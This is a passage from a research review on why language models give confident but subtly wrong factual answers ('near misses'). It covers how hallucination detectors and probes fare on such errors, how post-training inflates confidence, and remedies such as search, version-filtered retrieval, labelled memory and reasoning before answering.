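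Another reader thought that models often do know the answer, because they correct themselves when asked again. Earlier experiments support this. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro stored most of the facts it failed to recall, so a model may fail to answer even when the fact was in its training data. But a model that fails to retrieve a stored fact is in much the same position as one that never learned it, and may guess in the same way, so both explanations can apply to the same error.

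Alexander goes further and claims that a model knows it is guessing, because researchers see features related to deception when it makes things up. He cites no study. One reader replied that brain activity also differs between true and false memories in people who sincerely believe both. An internal difference may help researchers detect a guess, but it does not show that the model is aware of guessing.

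### Recognising a name

Assistants do decline some questions, so something in them must separate subjects they can discuss from subjects they cannot. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal vector down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

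The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if a model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They looked for features that were active at the last token of names in one group but rarely in the other. The best features worked across all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for "Michael Joordan". The second was also active for two invented titles, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

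These features affect whether the assistant version of the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent details, as it did about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the model normally declined to answer questions about. The unknown-entity feature also weakened the attention heads that extract a subject's attributes, which suggests that it interferes with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

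The interventions were large, about twice the length of the model's own vector, and had weaker effects in the two bigger models. The study also left out every entity for which a model got exactly one attribute right. Near misses seem especially likely for those entities, because the model has some information about them but not the requested fact.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined a case of that kind by tracing connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features for declining to answer that were active by default when a user asked a question. Features for familiar names suppressed them, which let the model respond. This works well if the model can also recall the requested fact. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper by other people. The researchers think his name was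 familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he had written.

That answer is a substitution, since the paper is real but other researchers in the same field wrote it. The refusal mechanism can explain why the model answered at all, but not why it named that paper. That could be, for example, an informed guess or the result of a strong association between Karpathy and image recognition. The tracing covers only a few prompts in one model and relies on a simplified copy of that model.

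If this account is right, near misses should be most common for moderately familiar subjects. A model would decline questions about unfamiliar names and answer correctly about the most famous ones. OpenAI makes a similar point about languages. A model with no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

### Slightly altered names

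A name that only resembles a known one can also trigger recognition. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) took the names of 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia and changed each by one edit, such as an added letter. They then asked three models whether they knew a real person with exactly that name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 linked 66.0% of the altered names to the original person, GPT-5.6 Luna 79.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%.

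These figures do not measure confusion, because the prompt asked for similar names. It instructed the models to say if they did not know the exact name, and then to give any known person's name that closely resembled it. A model that replied with the original person was following instructions.

Correcting the spelling is usually sensible. Someone who asks when "Michael Joordan" was born has most likely mistyped, and the basketball player's birth date is a helpful reply, especially if the model mentions the correction. But if the user meant a different person whose name really is spelled that way, the same reply is a substitution error. The model cannot tell which person the user meant from the altered name alone.

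The study also tested whether the models would attach a famous person's details to an altered version of that person's name. They read short texts that gave no occupation, such as a note that someone had joined a choir, and had to label the person's occupation from the text alone. When the text used the exact famous name, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time. When the name was altered, it added remembered details in about 1% of cases, and the other two models never did. The instruction to use only the text probably kept these figures low, so an ordinary question about an altered name might produce more substitutions.

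The responses to unrelated made-up names are better evidence of false familiarity. Although the prompt told the models not to guess, Gemini claimed to know a specific real person for 19.9% of these names, GPT for 14.5% and Claude for 5.1%. Wang and Song excluded names of notable people, but some may belong to real people with little coverage. If a false sense of familiarity can prevent a refusal, the models could invent biographies for some of these names.

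Wang and Song also changed the incentives in the prompt. When they promised GPT a bonus for every specific label, its rate of unsupported occupations for famous names, relative to made-up ones, rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. The other two models hardly changed. This supports the idea that rewards can discourage a model from declining to answer, at least for GPT. But about 98% of the details GPT supplied were true of the celebrity, so it was mostly recalling facts when it should have declined, rather than guessing.

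### Telling guesses from retrieval errors

Repeated sampling gives some indication of whether a model guessed or retrieved the wrong fact, which a single wrong answer cannot show. If the model guesses evenly among 30 plausible values, two independent samples will agree only about 3% of the time. If one wrong fact has 90% of the probability, they will agree at least 81% of the time. By this standard, the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave look like guesses.

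A stable answer is harder to interpret. Greedy decoding usually repeats even a weak guess, so the test needs sampling. A guess can also be stable because the model has a strong default, such as naming the largest city in a state. Models also repeat some of their most confident errors, regardless of the cause.

Checking whether the wrong value belongs to a specific rival can help distinguish a mix-up from a guess. GPT-5.6 Sol's reproducible wrong-state answers match the values of other states, but a guess of about the right size can match one by chance. A match is more informative when the value is unusual and the rival is closely related to the subject. Researchers could also ask the model the same question about an invented subject of the same kind. If the model gives the same value, that value is probably a default.

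| Observation | Expected from a guess | Expected from retrieving a rival fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Several plausible values, unless one default dominates | Mostly the same wrong value |
| Match with a specific rival | No more often than chance | More often than chance, including for unusual values |
| Same question about an invented subject | Similar answers | The rival's value seldom appears |

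The results for GPT-5-mini suggest a way to estimate how often wrong answers would match a related fact by chance. Researchers could collect questions that a model declines, tell it to guess, and measure how often its wrong guesses match a related fact. They could then compare that rate with the rate for errors the model makes on similar questions without being told to guess. If the second rate were clearly higher, that would suggest that retrieval of rival facts produces matches beyond those from guessing. The comparison would be imperfect because a model probably knows less about the questions it declines, which would make its guesses less informed.

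## Why near misses look confident and escape detection

Several methods for detecting false answers sample a model repeatedly and treat variation in its answers as a sign of guessing. This doesn't help when the model repeats the same error. If a model is asked where Obama was born and answers "Chicago" in all ten samples, the samples give no sign that the answer is wrong.

### Two families of detector

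Some detectors look only at the model's output. The simplest treats a low probability for the answer's tokens as a warning sign. Others ask the model whether its answer is true, or draw several samples and measure how far they agree. Semantic entropy refines this last method by grouping answers with the same meaning, so that "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" count as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, the entropy is

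$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If a model answers "Chicago" in all ten samples, the entropy is 0. If it answers "Columbus" four times, "Cleveland" three times and "Dayton" three times, the entropy is about 1.09 nats. All these methods assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong.

Other detectors use hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it answers. Researchers label a set of the model's answers as right or wrong and train a probe to predict these labels from the vectors. This method assumes that right and wrong answers have different hidden states, and that the difference carries over to new questions.

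The usual score for a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. If a model had 99% confidence in every correct answer and 98% in every error, a detector using that confidence would separate them perfectly, but the model would be badly overconfident in its errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, because one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence is wrong.

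### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues suspected that detectors respond to whether a model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. They tested this on the base versions (before post-training) of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 12,293 prompts that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed from $P$ to $Q$. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

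$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The measured change is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and about 0.69 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. An error counted as associated if its change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's figures were similar.

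Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. By layer 25 of Llama, the last-position vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. In unassociated errors, little information about the subject had reached the last position, so the prompts' shared wording kept the vectors similar.

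The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on each kind of error.

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last-position vector | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
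| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

At a moderate threshold, the best Llama probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught only 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Agreement among five samples showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama's unassociated errors and 0.62 for its associated ones.

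The researchers also tried training Llama to refuse. They paired 1,000 errors, either associated or unassociated, with refusals and kept the original answers for 1,000 correct responses. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new unassociated errors. But it also refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so it could not tell those two groups apart. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new associated errors only to 33%.

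These figures are not detection rates for near misses, because associated errors can be far from the truth and near misses can occur without depending on the subject. The labelling may also make associated errors look harder to detect. Blocking the subject can change a sharply peaked set of probabilities more than a flat one, so the associated group probably contains the more confident errors. A detector based on probability would then do badly on that group largely because of how the errors were labelled. This explains less of the poor result for the probes, which do not use the probabilities directly.

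### What post-training does to confidence

Most people use assistants, not base models. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their assistant versions on 22,267 questions. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Mallen and colleagues' PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects.

An error counted as highly confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. This is a looser standard than 95% confidence in the whole answer. Once a model has begun a name, the remaining tokens are often almost certain, so a four-token name can qualify even if its first token had a probability of only 0.82.

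The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, assistant | Increase | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong, base | Share wrong, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
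| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The base models were well calibrated at this level, with 96 to 97% of their near-certain answers correct, compared with only 74 to 90% for the assistants. The increase of 10 to 35 times somewhat overstates the change in risk, because the assistants were also near-certain about more correct answers. The chance that a near-certain answer was wrong rose by a factor of about 3 to 10, which is still a large loss of calibration.

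Sampling did not expose most of these errors. When the researchers drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, the assistants repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for assistants, which is close to chance.

Chat formatting could cause some of the extra confidence, so the researchers also tested three assistants without it. Near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect, but their counts don't support this very well. Without the chat format, near-certain errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B, and from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B, leaving only about 15 to 51% of the increase over the base models. The comparison with the base models is also imperfect, because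 they saw two worked examples and the assistants did not.

Better evidence that training is to blame is that near-certain errors increased at each step in Tülu 3, a well-documented model family built on Llama-3.1-8B. The base model made 63 such errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Answer length stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the rise.

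The exact size of the increase in near-certain errors is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors rise 35-fold to 1,768 in the main comparison, but tenfold to 924 in the formatting test. The main table also shows every assistant as less accurate than its base model, while a breakdown in the appendix shows the opposite. Near-certain errors become much more common in every version of the results.

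### A late lead for the wrong answer

Huang, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network this certainty appears. Through roughly the first 85% of Mistral-7B's layers, the top token led the runner-up by no more than about 0.3 logits. The lead then grew to more than 4 within three layers. A lead of 4 logits makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up.

Correct answers that ended with the same certainty followed almost the same path, so a late surge in certainty is not a sign of error. The logit lens can also give inaccurate readings of middle layers, so some of the apparent indecision there may come from the method.

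When two assistant models made near-certain errors, the first token of the correct answer often ranked far below the top. Its median rank was 5th or 6th on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 16th or 42nd on PopQA. The researchers therefore say these errors do not come from "near-miss confusion", meaning that the correct token was seldom a close competitor.

The answers were still often close to the truth. In a sample of 500 errors made with near certainty, the researchers classed 44% as close in topic to the correct answer, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of a spy novel. Another 32% were more typical or prominent than the correct answer, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. A further 15% were contemporaries of the correct answer, such as Yukio Mishima instead of Yasunari Kawabata as the winner of the 1968 Nobel Prize in Literature.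 Most of the answers in these groups are probably near misses. This is the most direct evidence that near misses make up a large share of confident errors, at least in models of this size.

### Filtering the errors out

The researchers tried five ways of catching near-certain errors without retraining the model:

- a prompt inviting it to admit uncertainty
- a second turn in which it reviewed its answer
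- a vote among several samples
- a decoding method that subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer from those of the last
- a cut-off based on entropy

Each method had to keep at least 97% of the near-certain correct answers, and none removed more than about 8% of the errors.

This limit depends heavily on the 97% requirement. The prompt inviting Qwen3-8B to admit uncertainty removed 75% of its near-certain errors but also 35% of its correct answers. About 74% of that model's near-certain answers were correct, so for every 100 of them the prompt would remove about 19 errors and 26 correct answers. That would be worthwhile only if a false answer did at least 1.3 times as much harm as a correct answer did good, which might be true for a medical service but probably not for a quiz app.

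### Limiting confidence during training

Huang, Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of post-training. DPO uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\Delta$ be how much further the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this training, measured in log-probability. The loss for each pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

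where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training always rewards a larger gap. The researchers argue that when a model knows neither answer, it can widen the gap only by becoming more certain without knowing more.

This argument is incomplete. The pressure never reaches zero, but by $\beta\Delta = 5$ it has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength. The pressure also applies to the training pairs, which were general instructions, so the argument does not explain why certainty should grow on unrelated factual questions.

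Their remedy replaces $\beta\Delta$ with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a cap:

$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the original model's first-token distribution and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. With the main settings, $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the cap is 3.8 when the original model puts all its probability on one token and about 1.4 when it spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary. Once a pair reaches its cap, training on it no longer changes the model.

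In a stress test that trained Mistral-7B's assistant for ten passes over the preference data, the cap reduced near-certain errors most after eight passes, when there were 1,559, or 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 with ordinary DPO. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The assistant had made 1,615 near-certain errors before this training, so the cap mainly prevented new ones and removed few existing ones. The cap also kept accuracy at 47.6%, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 43.8%.

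A fixed cap worked almost as well as the entropy-based one. In a smaller test with 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 near-certain errors, the fixed cap 142 and the entropy-based cap 138. On Qwen3-8B, where DPO did not inflate confidence, the cap made no real difference. In the Mistral tests, the cap also made errors easier to detect, raising the AUROC of sample agreement from 0.51 under ordinary DPO to 0.66.

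### Do hidden states encode truth?

Cheang and colleagues' conclusion challenges a common view that a model's hidden states show whether its answer is true. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, made a strong case for that view using four Mistral and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that probes work best on the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral's assistant model on TriviaQA, probing the answer tokens raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on logits reached 0.75.

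Some of their other results are closer to Cheang and colleagues' position. A probe trained on one kind of task seldom beat the logits on another, so it had not learned a general signal of truth. The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to predict the pattern of responses. The probes were good at identifying questions that drew many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but poor at identifying those where the model kept repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

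Their best evidence for a truth signal comes from using a probe to choose among the 30 samples. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. All the samples answered the same question, so familiarity with the subject cannot explain the probe's choices. The probe might still be detecting which answer is more strongly linked to the subject, rather than which is true. That would usually identify the right answer, but it would fail in cases like "Chicago", where the wrong answer may have the stronger link.

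Huang, Li and colleagues' probes separated near-certain errors from near-certain correct answers in Mistral-7B models with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82, clearly better than the 0.57 to 0.63 for Mistral's associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' earlier study. Part of the difference could come from the questions. Huang, Li and colleagues report that 72% of the Mistral assistant's near-certain errors came from PopQA, compared with only half of its near-certain correct answers. If the probe's data had the same mix, a probe that could only tell the two question sets apart would score about 0.61. Cheang and colleagues used a narrower set of questions about people, which gave probes fewer such clues.

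Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, suggest that both sides may be partly right. In 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, they blocked attention from the key words of the question and checked whether a probe's classification of the answer changed. In some cases it did, so the signal depended on information flowing from the question to the answer. In others, the classification stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question, so the signal came from the answer itself. Question-dependent signals were more common for popular subjects, and answer-only signals were more common for obscure ones.

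Adjusting for this difference raised the AUROC on PopQA from 0.89 to 0.94 for Llama-3-8B. But Luo and colleagues did not score associated errors separately. Those errors mostly concern popular subjects, and information flows from question to answer in the same way as in correct responses, so they could still be the errors the improved probe misses.

Probes may also add little to what the output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined several output signals, including the text of the answer, and then added hidden states. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 on an open-ended task and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. For the open-ended task, they asked two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for the catalogue numbers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques. They counted an answer as wrong only if the number did not exist,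 so a real number for a different weakness counted as correct, and the task did not test whether substitutions could be detected.

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods and found that detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. Hidden states were more informative than output signals when no rewording produced the right answer. This is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' results, in which the last-position probe was the best detector of associated errors but still a poor one.

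High scores on other benchmarks do not settle the dispute. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports that simple linear probes do nearly as well as more complex ones across three assistant models, but a linear signal could reflect familiarity as easily as truth. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies numerical questions in finance, also warns that reported progress depends heavily on how researchers build and score their benchmarks. None of these studies reports a fairer test for near misses, which would compare right and wrong answers given with similar confidence to the same type of question about equally familiar subjects.

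### Popular or obscure subjects

The two main studies seem to disagree about which subjects produce the most hard-to-detect errors. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the most popular group, Llama answered 52% of questions correctly, and made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. In the least popular group, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%. Associated errors therefore made up about 29% of all errors on popular subjects but only 1% on obscure ones. Huang, Li and colleagues found that near-certain errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month, which they describe as the middle and long tail.

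They counted different errors in different models. An associated error depends on the subject, whereas a near-certain error is any wrong answer to which the model gives a high probability, including a default answer that hardly depends on the subject. Cheang and colleagues also used base models, which tend to spread probability widely when they make unassociated errors. Post-training could make many of these errors look confident, which would add near-certain errors on less familiar subjects without changing where associated errors occur.

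The disagreement may also be smaller than the labels make it seem. A page with 9,000 views a month is not obscure, and a peak in that range would fit the earlier suggestion that near misses are most common for moderately familiar subjects. Researchers could check by applying both labels to the same assistant's errors and plotting them against the same page views. Until then, popularity is a poor guide to which confident answers to trust, although Ni and colleagues found that it can help when combined with counts of how often the subject and answer appear together.

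### How far the results carry over

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Within that range, greater size did not reduce near-certain errors, which made up 7.9% of all answers for Qwen3-8B's assistant and 9.3% for Qwen3-14B's. But two sizes of one model are weak evidence about much larger systems with different post-training.

Current systems do repeat errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same wrong number twice on a third of Feng's Medicaid questions, and comparing the two answers would have missed all of these errors. Checking for agreement is still useful in large models. In Kalai and colleagues' tests with a penalty for errors, GPT-5 scored higher when it declined to answer if two answers conflicted. The near-random results for 7-billion-parameter assistants may therefore be too pessimistic for large models, though the GPT-5 tests covered all answers,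 not only the near-certain ones.

Post-training also does not inevitably make models overconfident, since some recent assistants guess far less often than others on AA-Omniscience. It is unknown whether the errors that the more cautious models still make are mostly associated ones. If refusal training works as it did for Llama-3-8B, it would remove unassociated errors first and leave fewer errors that are harder to detect.

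## Ways to reduce near misses

The right remedy for a near miss depends on its cause. A model may never have learned the fact, may have learned it but fail to retrieve it, or may retrieve it and still favour a rival answer. Some remedies correct the error, while others only turn it into an abstention. For example, a model that would have given Obama's birthplace as "Chicago" might look it up and answer "Honolulu", or it might say it is unsure. Most studies report total errors, so there is little direct evidence on near misses.

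### Looking the fact up

A model with a search tool can read an answer instead of recalling it from its parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. In principle, this helps regardless of why the model failed to recall the answer.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four commercial models in August 2026 on 783 questions about facts from before their training data ended, both with and without search. With search, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 41% to 75%. It chose to search on 681 questions. It corrected 295 of the 438 answers it had got wrong without search, but got 33 wrong that it had previously got right. Search fees were about one cent per question. The paper reports smaller gains for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but those figures don't match its counts of answers that search corrected and answers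 that search made wrong.

The remaining errors were harder to recognise. The average gap between Haiku's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 14 to 26 percentage points. In a sample of its remaining errors, annotators blamed a poor search query for 58%, weak or outdated sources for 28%, and misuse of good evidence for 15%. Kale counted only total errors.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting near misses. It tests models in short conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and requires citations outside the coding tasks. A judge then checks whether each cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. One answer cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but got a detail wrong, saying the test covers time-sensitive knowledge when its creators required answers that do not change. The category that includes this error also includes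 unsupported claims that are not close to any truth, so it only approximates a count of near misses.

On the research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search reduced wrong references, the cruder error, by a larger proportion, so unsupported content went from two to three times as common as wrong references to four to eight times as common. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while detailed findings appear mostly in the full text, which the models often could not open.

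Search does not always help. In the coding tasks, the share of Opus 4.5's responses with an error rose slightly with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of information-seeking questions, found that search raised GPT-5.4's factuality score by only 0.006 and lowered Claude 4.6's by 0.026.

A model also has to decide to search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini searched on more than 90% of them, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 83% with search. Without it, the model had declined to answer about half the questions, so the gain came from replacing abstentions as well as errors. Mistral Small correctly answered 38 of the 39 questions it searched on, but it did not search on 152 others.

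Whether models searched depended partly on how the question was worded. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models by how often they searched and answered correctly, minus how often they failed to search when they needed to. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but only 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. "Where was Obama born?" contains no such cue, so a model that is confident in the wrong answer "Chicago" may not search to check it.

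An application can avoid this problem by searching every time. Kale tested GPT-5 on 288 questions about recent changes, such as who now holds an office. The model answered 71% correctly when it controlled its own searches, and 91% when a program searched Google for every question and gave it a summary of the top two results. The two set-ups used different search engines, so the decision to search may explain only part of the difference.

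### Near misses from retrieved text

Retrieval can confuse similar facts much as parametric memory does. Many systems represent each passage as a vector and fetch the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A company's 2022 and 2023 reports use almost the same language, so their vectors are close, like those of "Sydney" and "Canberra" in Marín's analysis. If the system fetches the wrong year's report, the model will give a substitution even if it reads the passage faithfully.

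Shared names can also make the right paper harder to find. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) found 148 papers in its collection that named a method "PRISM". A keyword search with an added clue about the research ranked the right paper first 66.2% of the time when two papers shared a name, and 52.8% when at least 20 did.

Software manuals can also cause near misses, because the right answer can differ between versions. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool, is stable. An ordinary RAG system also fetches the pages for versions 14 and 16, which give different answers. On 20 questions of this kind, the ordinary system got 11 right, while a system that first restricted the search to the requested version got all 20 right. With this filter, the model doesn't have to notice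 that a page is for the wrong version, but a person or program must first label every document with its version.

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from the official filings of 43 American companies. Keyword search found passages from the right year for 94% of questions about one company over time, compared with 75% for a vector search designed for finance. The vector search did better on comparisons between companies, but it found passages about more than one company in only 24% of cases. GPT-5 answered about 44% of these comparisons correctly when the researchers supplied the right passages, and at most 11% when it relied on retrieved ones. The two tests used different samples of questions, but the gap is too large for sampling to explain much of it.

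Models still produce some near misses when they have the right passages. One model in the same study credited a company's improved finances to another company, Cadiz, whose cash position had worsened. Another model found the correct figures of 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023 but swapped the years. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes an answer that wrongly combined facts from retrieved text about two unrelated defendants.

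### Outdated and misattributed memories

Some assistants store facts about a user's life and add the relevant ones to later prompts. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examined these prompts before any model answered them. If a user writes "the standup with Alex is at", the memory might supply the old time, 9:30, instead of the new one, 10:45, or the time of a meeting with a different Alex.

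One remedy for outdated memory entries is to give each changeable fact a label, such as "Alex, standup time", and to retire the old value when a new one arrives with the same label. With correct labels, the share of 1,200 test prompts containing an outdated value fell from 70.3% to zero. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the current value in 92.9% of completions with labelled memory and 70.4% without it.

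The method depends on accurate labels. If the system misses an update, the old value stays active alongside the new one. If it files an update under the wrong label, it can retire a value that is still correct. Four language models recognised 98% or more of the updates in reworded messages, compared with 81% for a simple set of rules. But the models sometimes chose the wrong label, such as confusing a meeting's room with its time, which the rules never did. As a result, only 56 to 64% of prompts were free of errors with the models' labels, compared with 78% with the rules. On LongMemEval, a public benchmark of long chat histories with no fixed list of labels, no method gave both versions of a fact the same label more than 6.2% of the time.

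Confusion between people needs a different remedy, because both people's entries are current. Favouring people connected with the current conversation cut wrong-person entries from 12.1% to 3.2% of prompts. The method could not work on a public set of conversations where the memory stored two people under the same name, "john".

Deng and Sinchaisri also tested whether the memory could return nothing when it held no answer. One rule returned nothing unless the best match clearly stood out from the other candidates and shared enough words with the request. On the public conversations, it refused 95.0% of 1,800 unanswerable requests, but also 73.9% of answerable ones. If 90 of every 100 requests were answerable, it would block about 67 useful answers to stop 9 or 10 bad ones. A second rule, which used a list of the six kinds of fact in the controlled test, refused all 60 unanswerable requests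 and only 0.2% of the answerable ones, but few real memories come with such a list.

This study is unusually informative about near misses because it counts outdated entries and entries about the wrong person separately. However, most of its figures describe what entered the prompt rather than what the model answered, and a model can ignore a wrong entry.

### Reasoning before answering

Writing out some reasoning first may help a model retrieve a fact that it has stored but cannot otherwise recall. This is surprising for a question like "Where was Obama born?", which has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They ran their detailed experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

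Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. One experiment replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with the filler. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which it made answers worse.

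The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it named the seventh when given filler, but the correct one when given the facts, which included the first nine kings. Gekhman and colleagues explain this as priming, in which related facts make the right one easier to recall. In this case, the facts may also have helped by ruling out the other nine kings.

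The benefit was larger when a question counted as solved if any of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Reasoning therefore helped the model produce some correct answers that it would otherwise hardly ever give. An application still has to choose among the samples, so this measure overstates the practical gain.

Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 11 for the most-viewed. For GPT-5, it cut the disadvantage of reversed questions from 9 points to 2, perhaps because the model can generate a candidate answer and then recall the fact in the more familiar direction. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts.

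Ravfogel and colleagues give a theoretical reason why writing out intermediate steps helps with chains of facts, such as "the mother of the wife of x". To answer in one step, their simplified transformer needs either a very large lookup table or subject vectors that hold every possible chain. With 16 relations and a chain of three, there are $16^3 = 4{,}096$ chains for each subject. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, the vector only has to hold the subject's own 16 attributes. The proof does not cover single facts, which have no chain to shorten.

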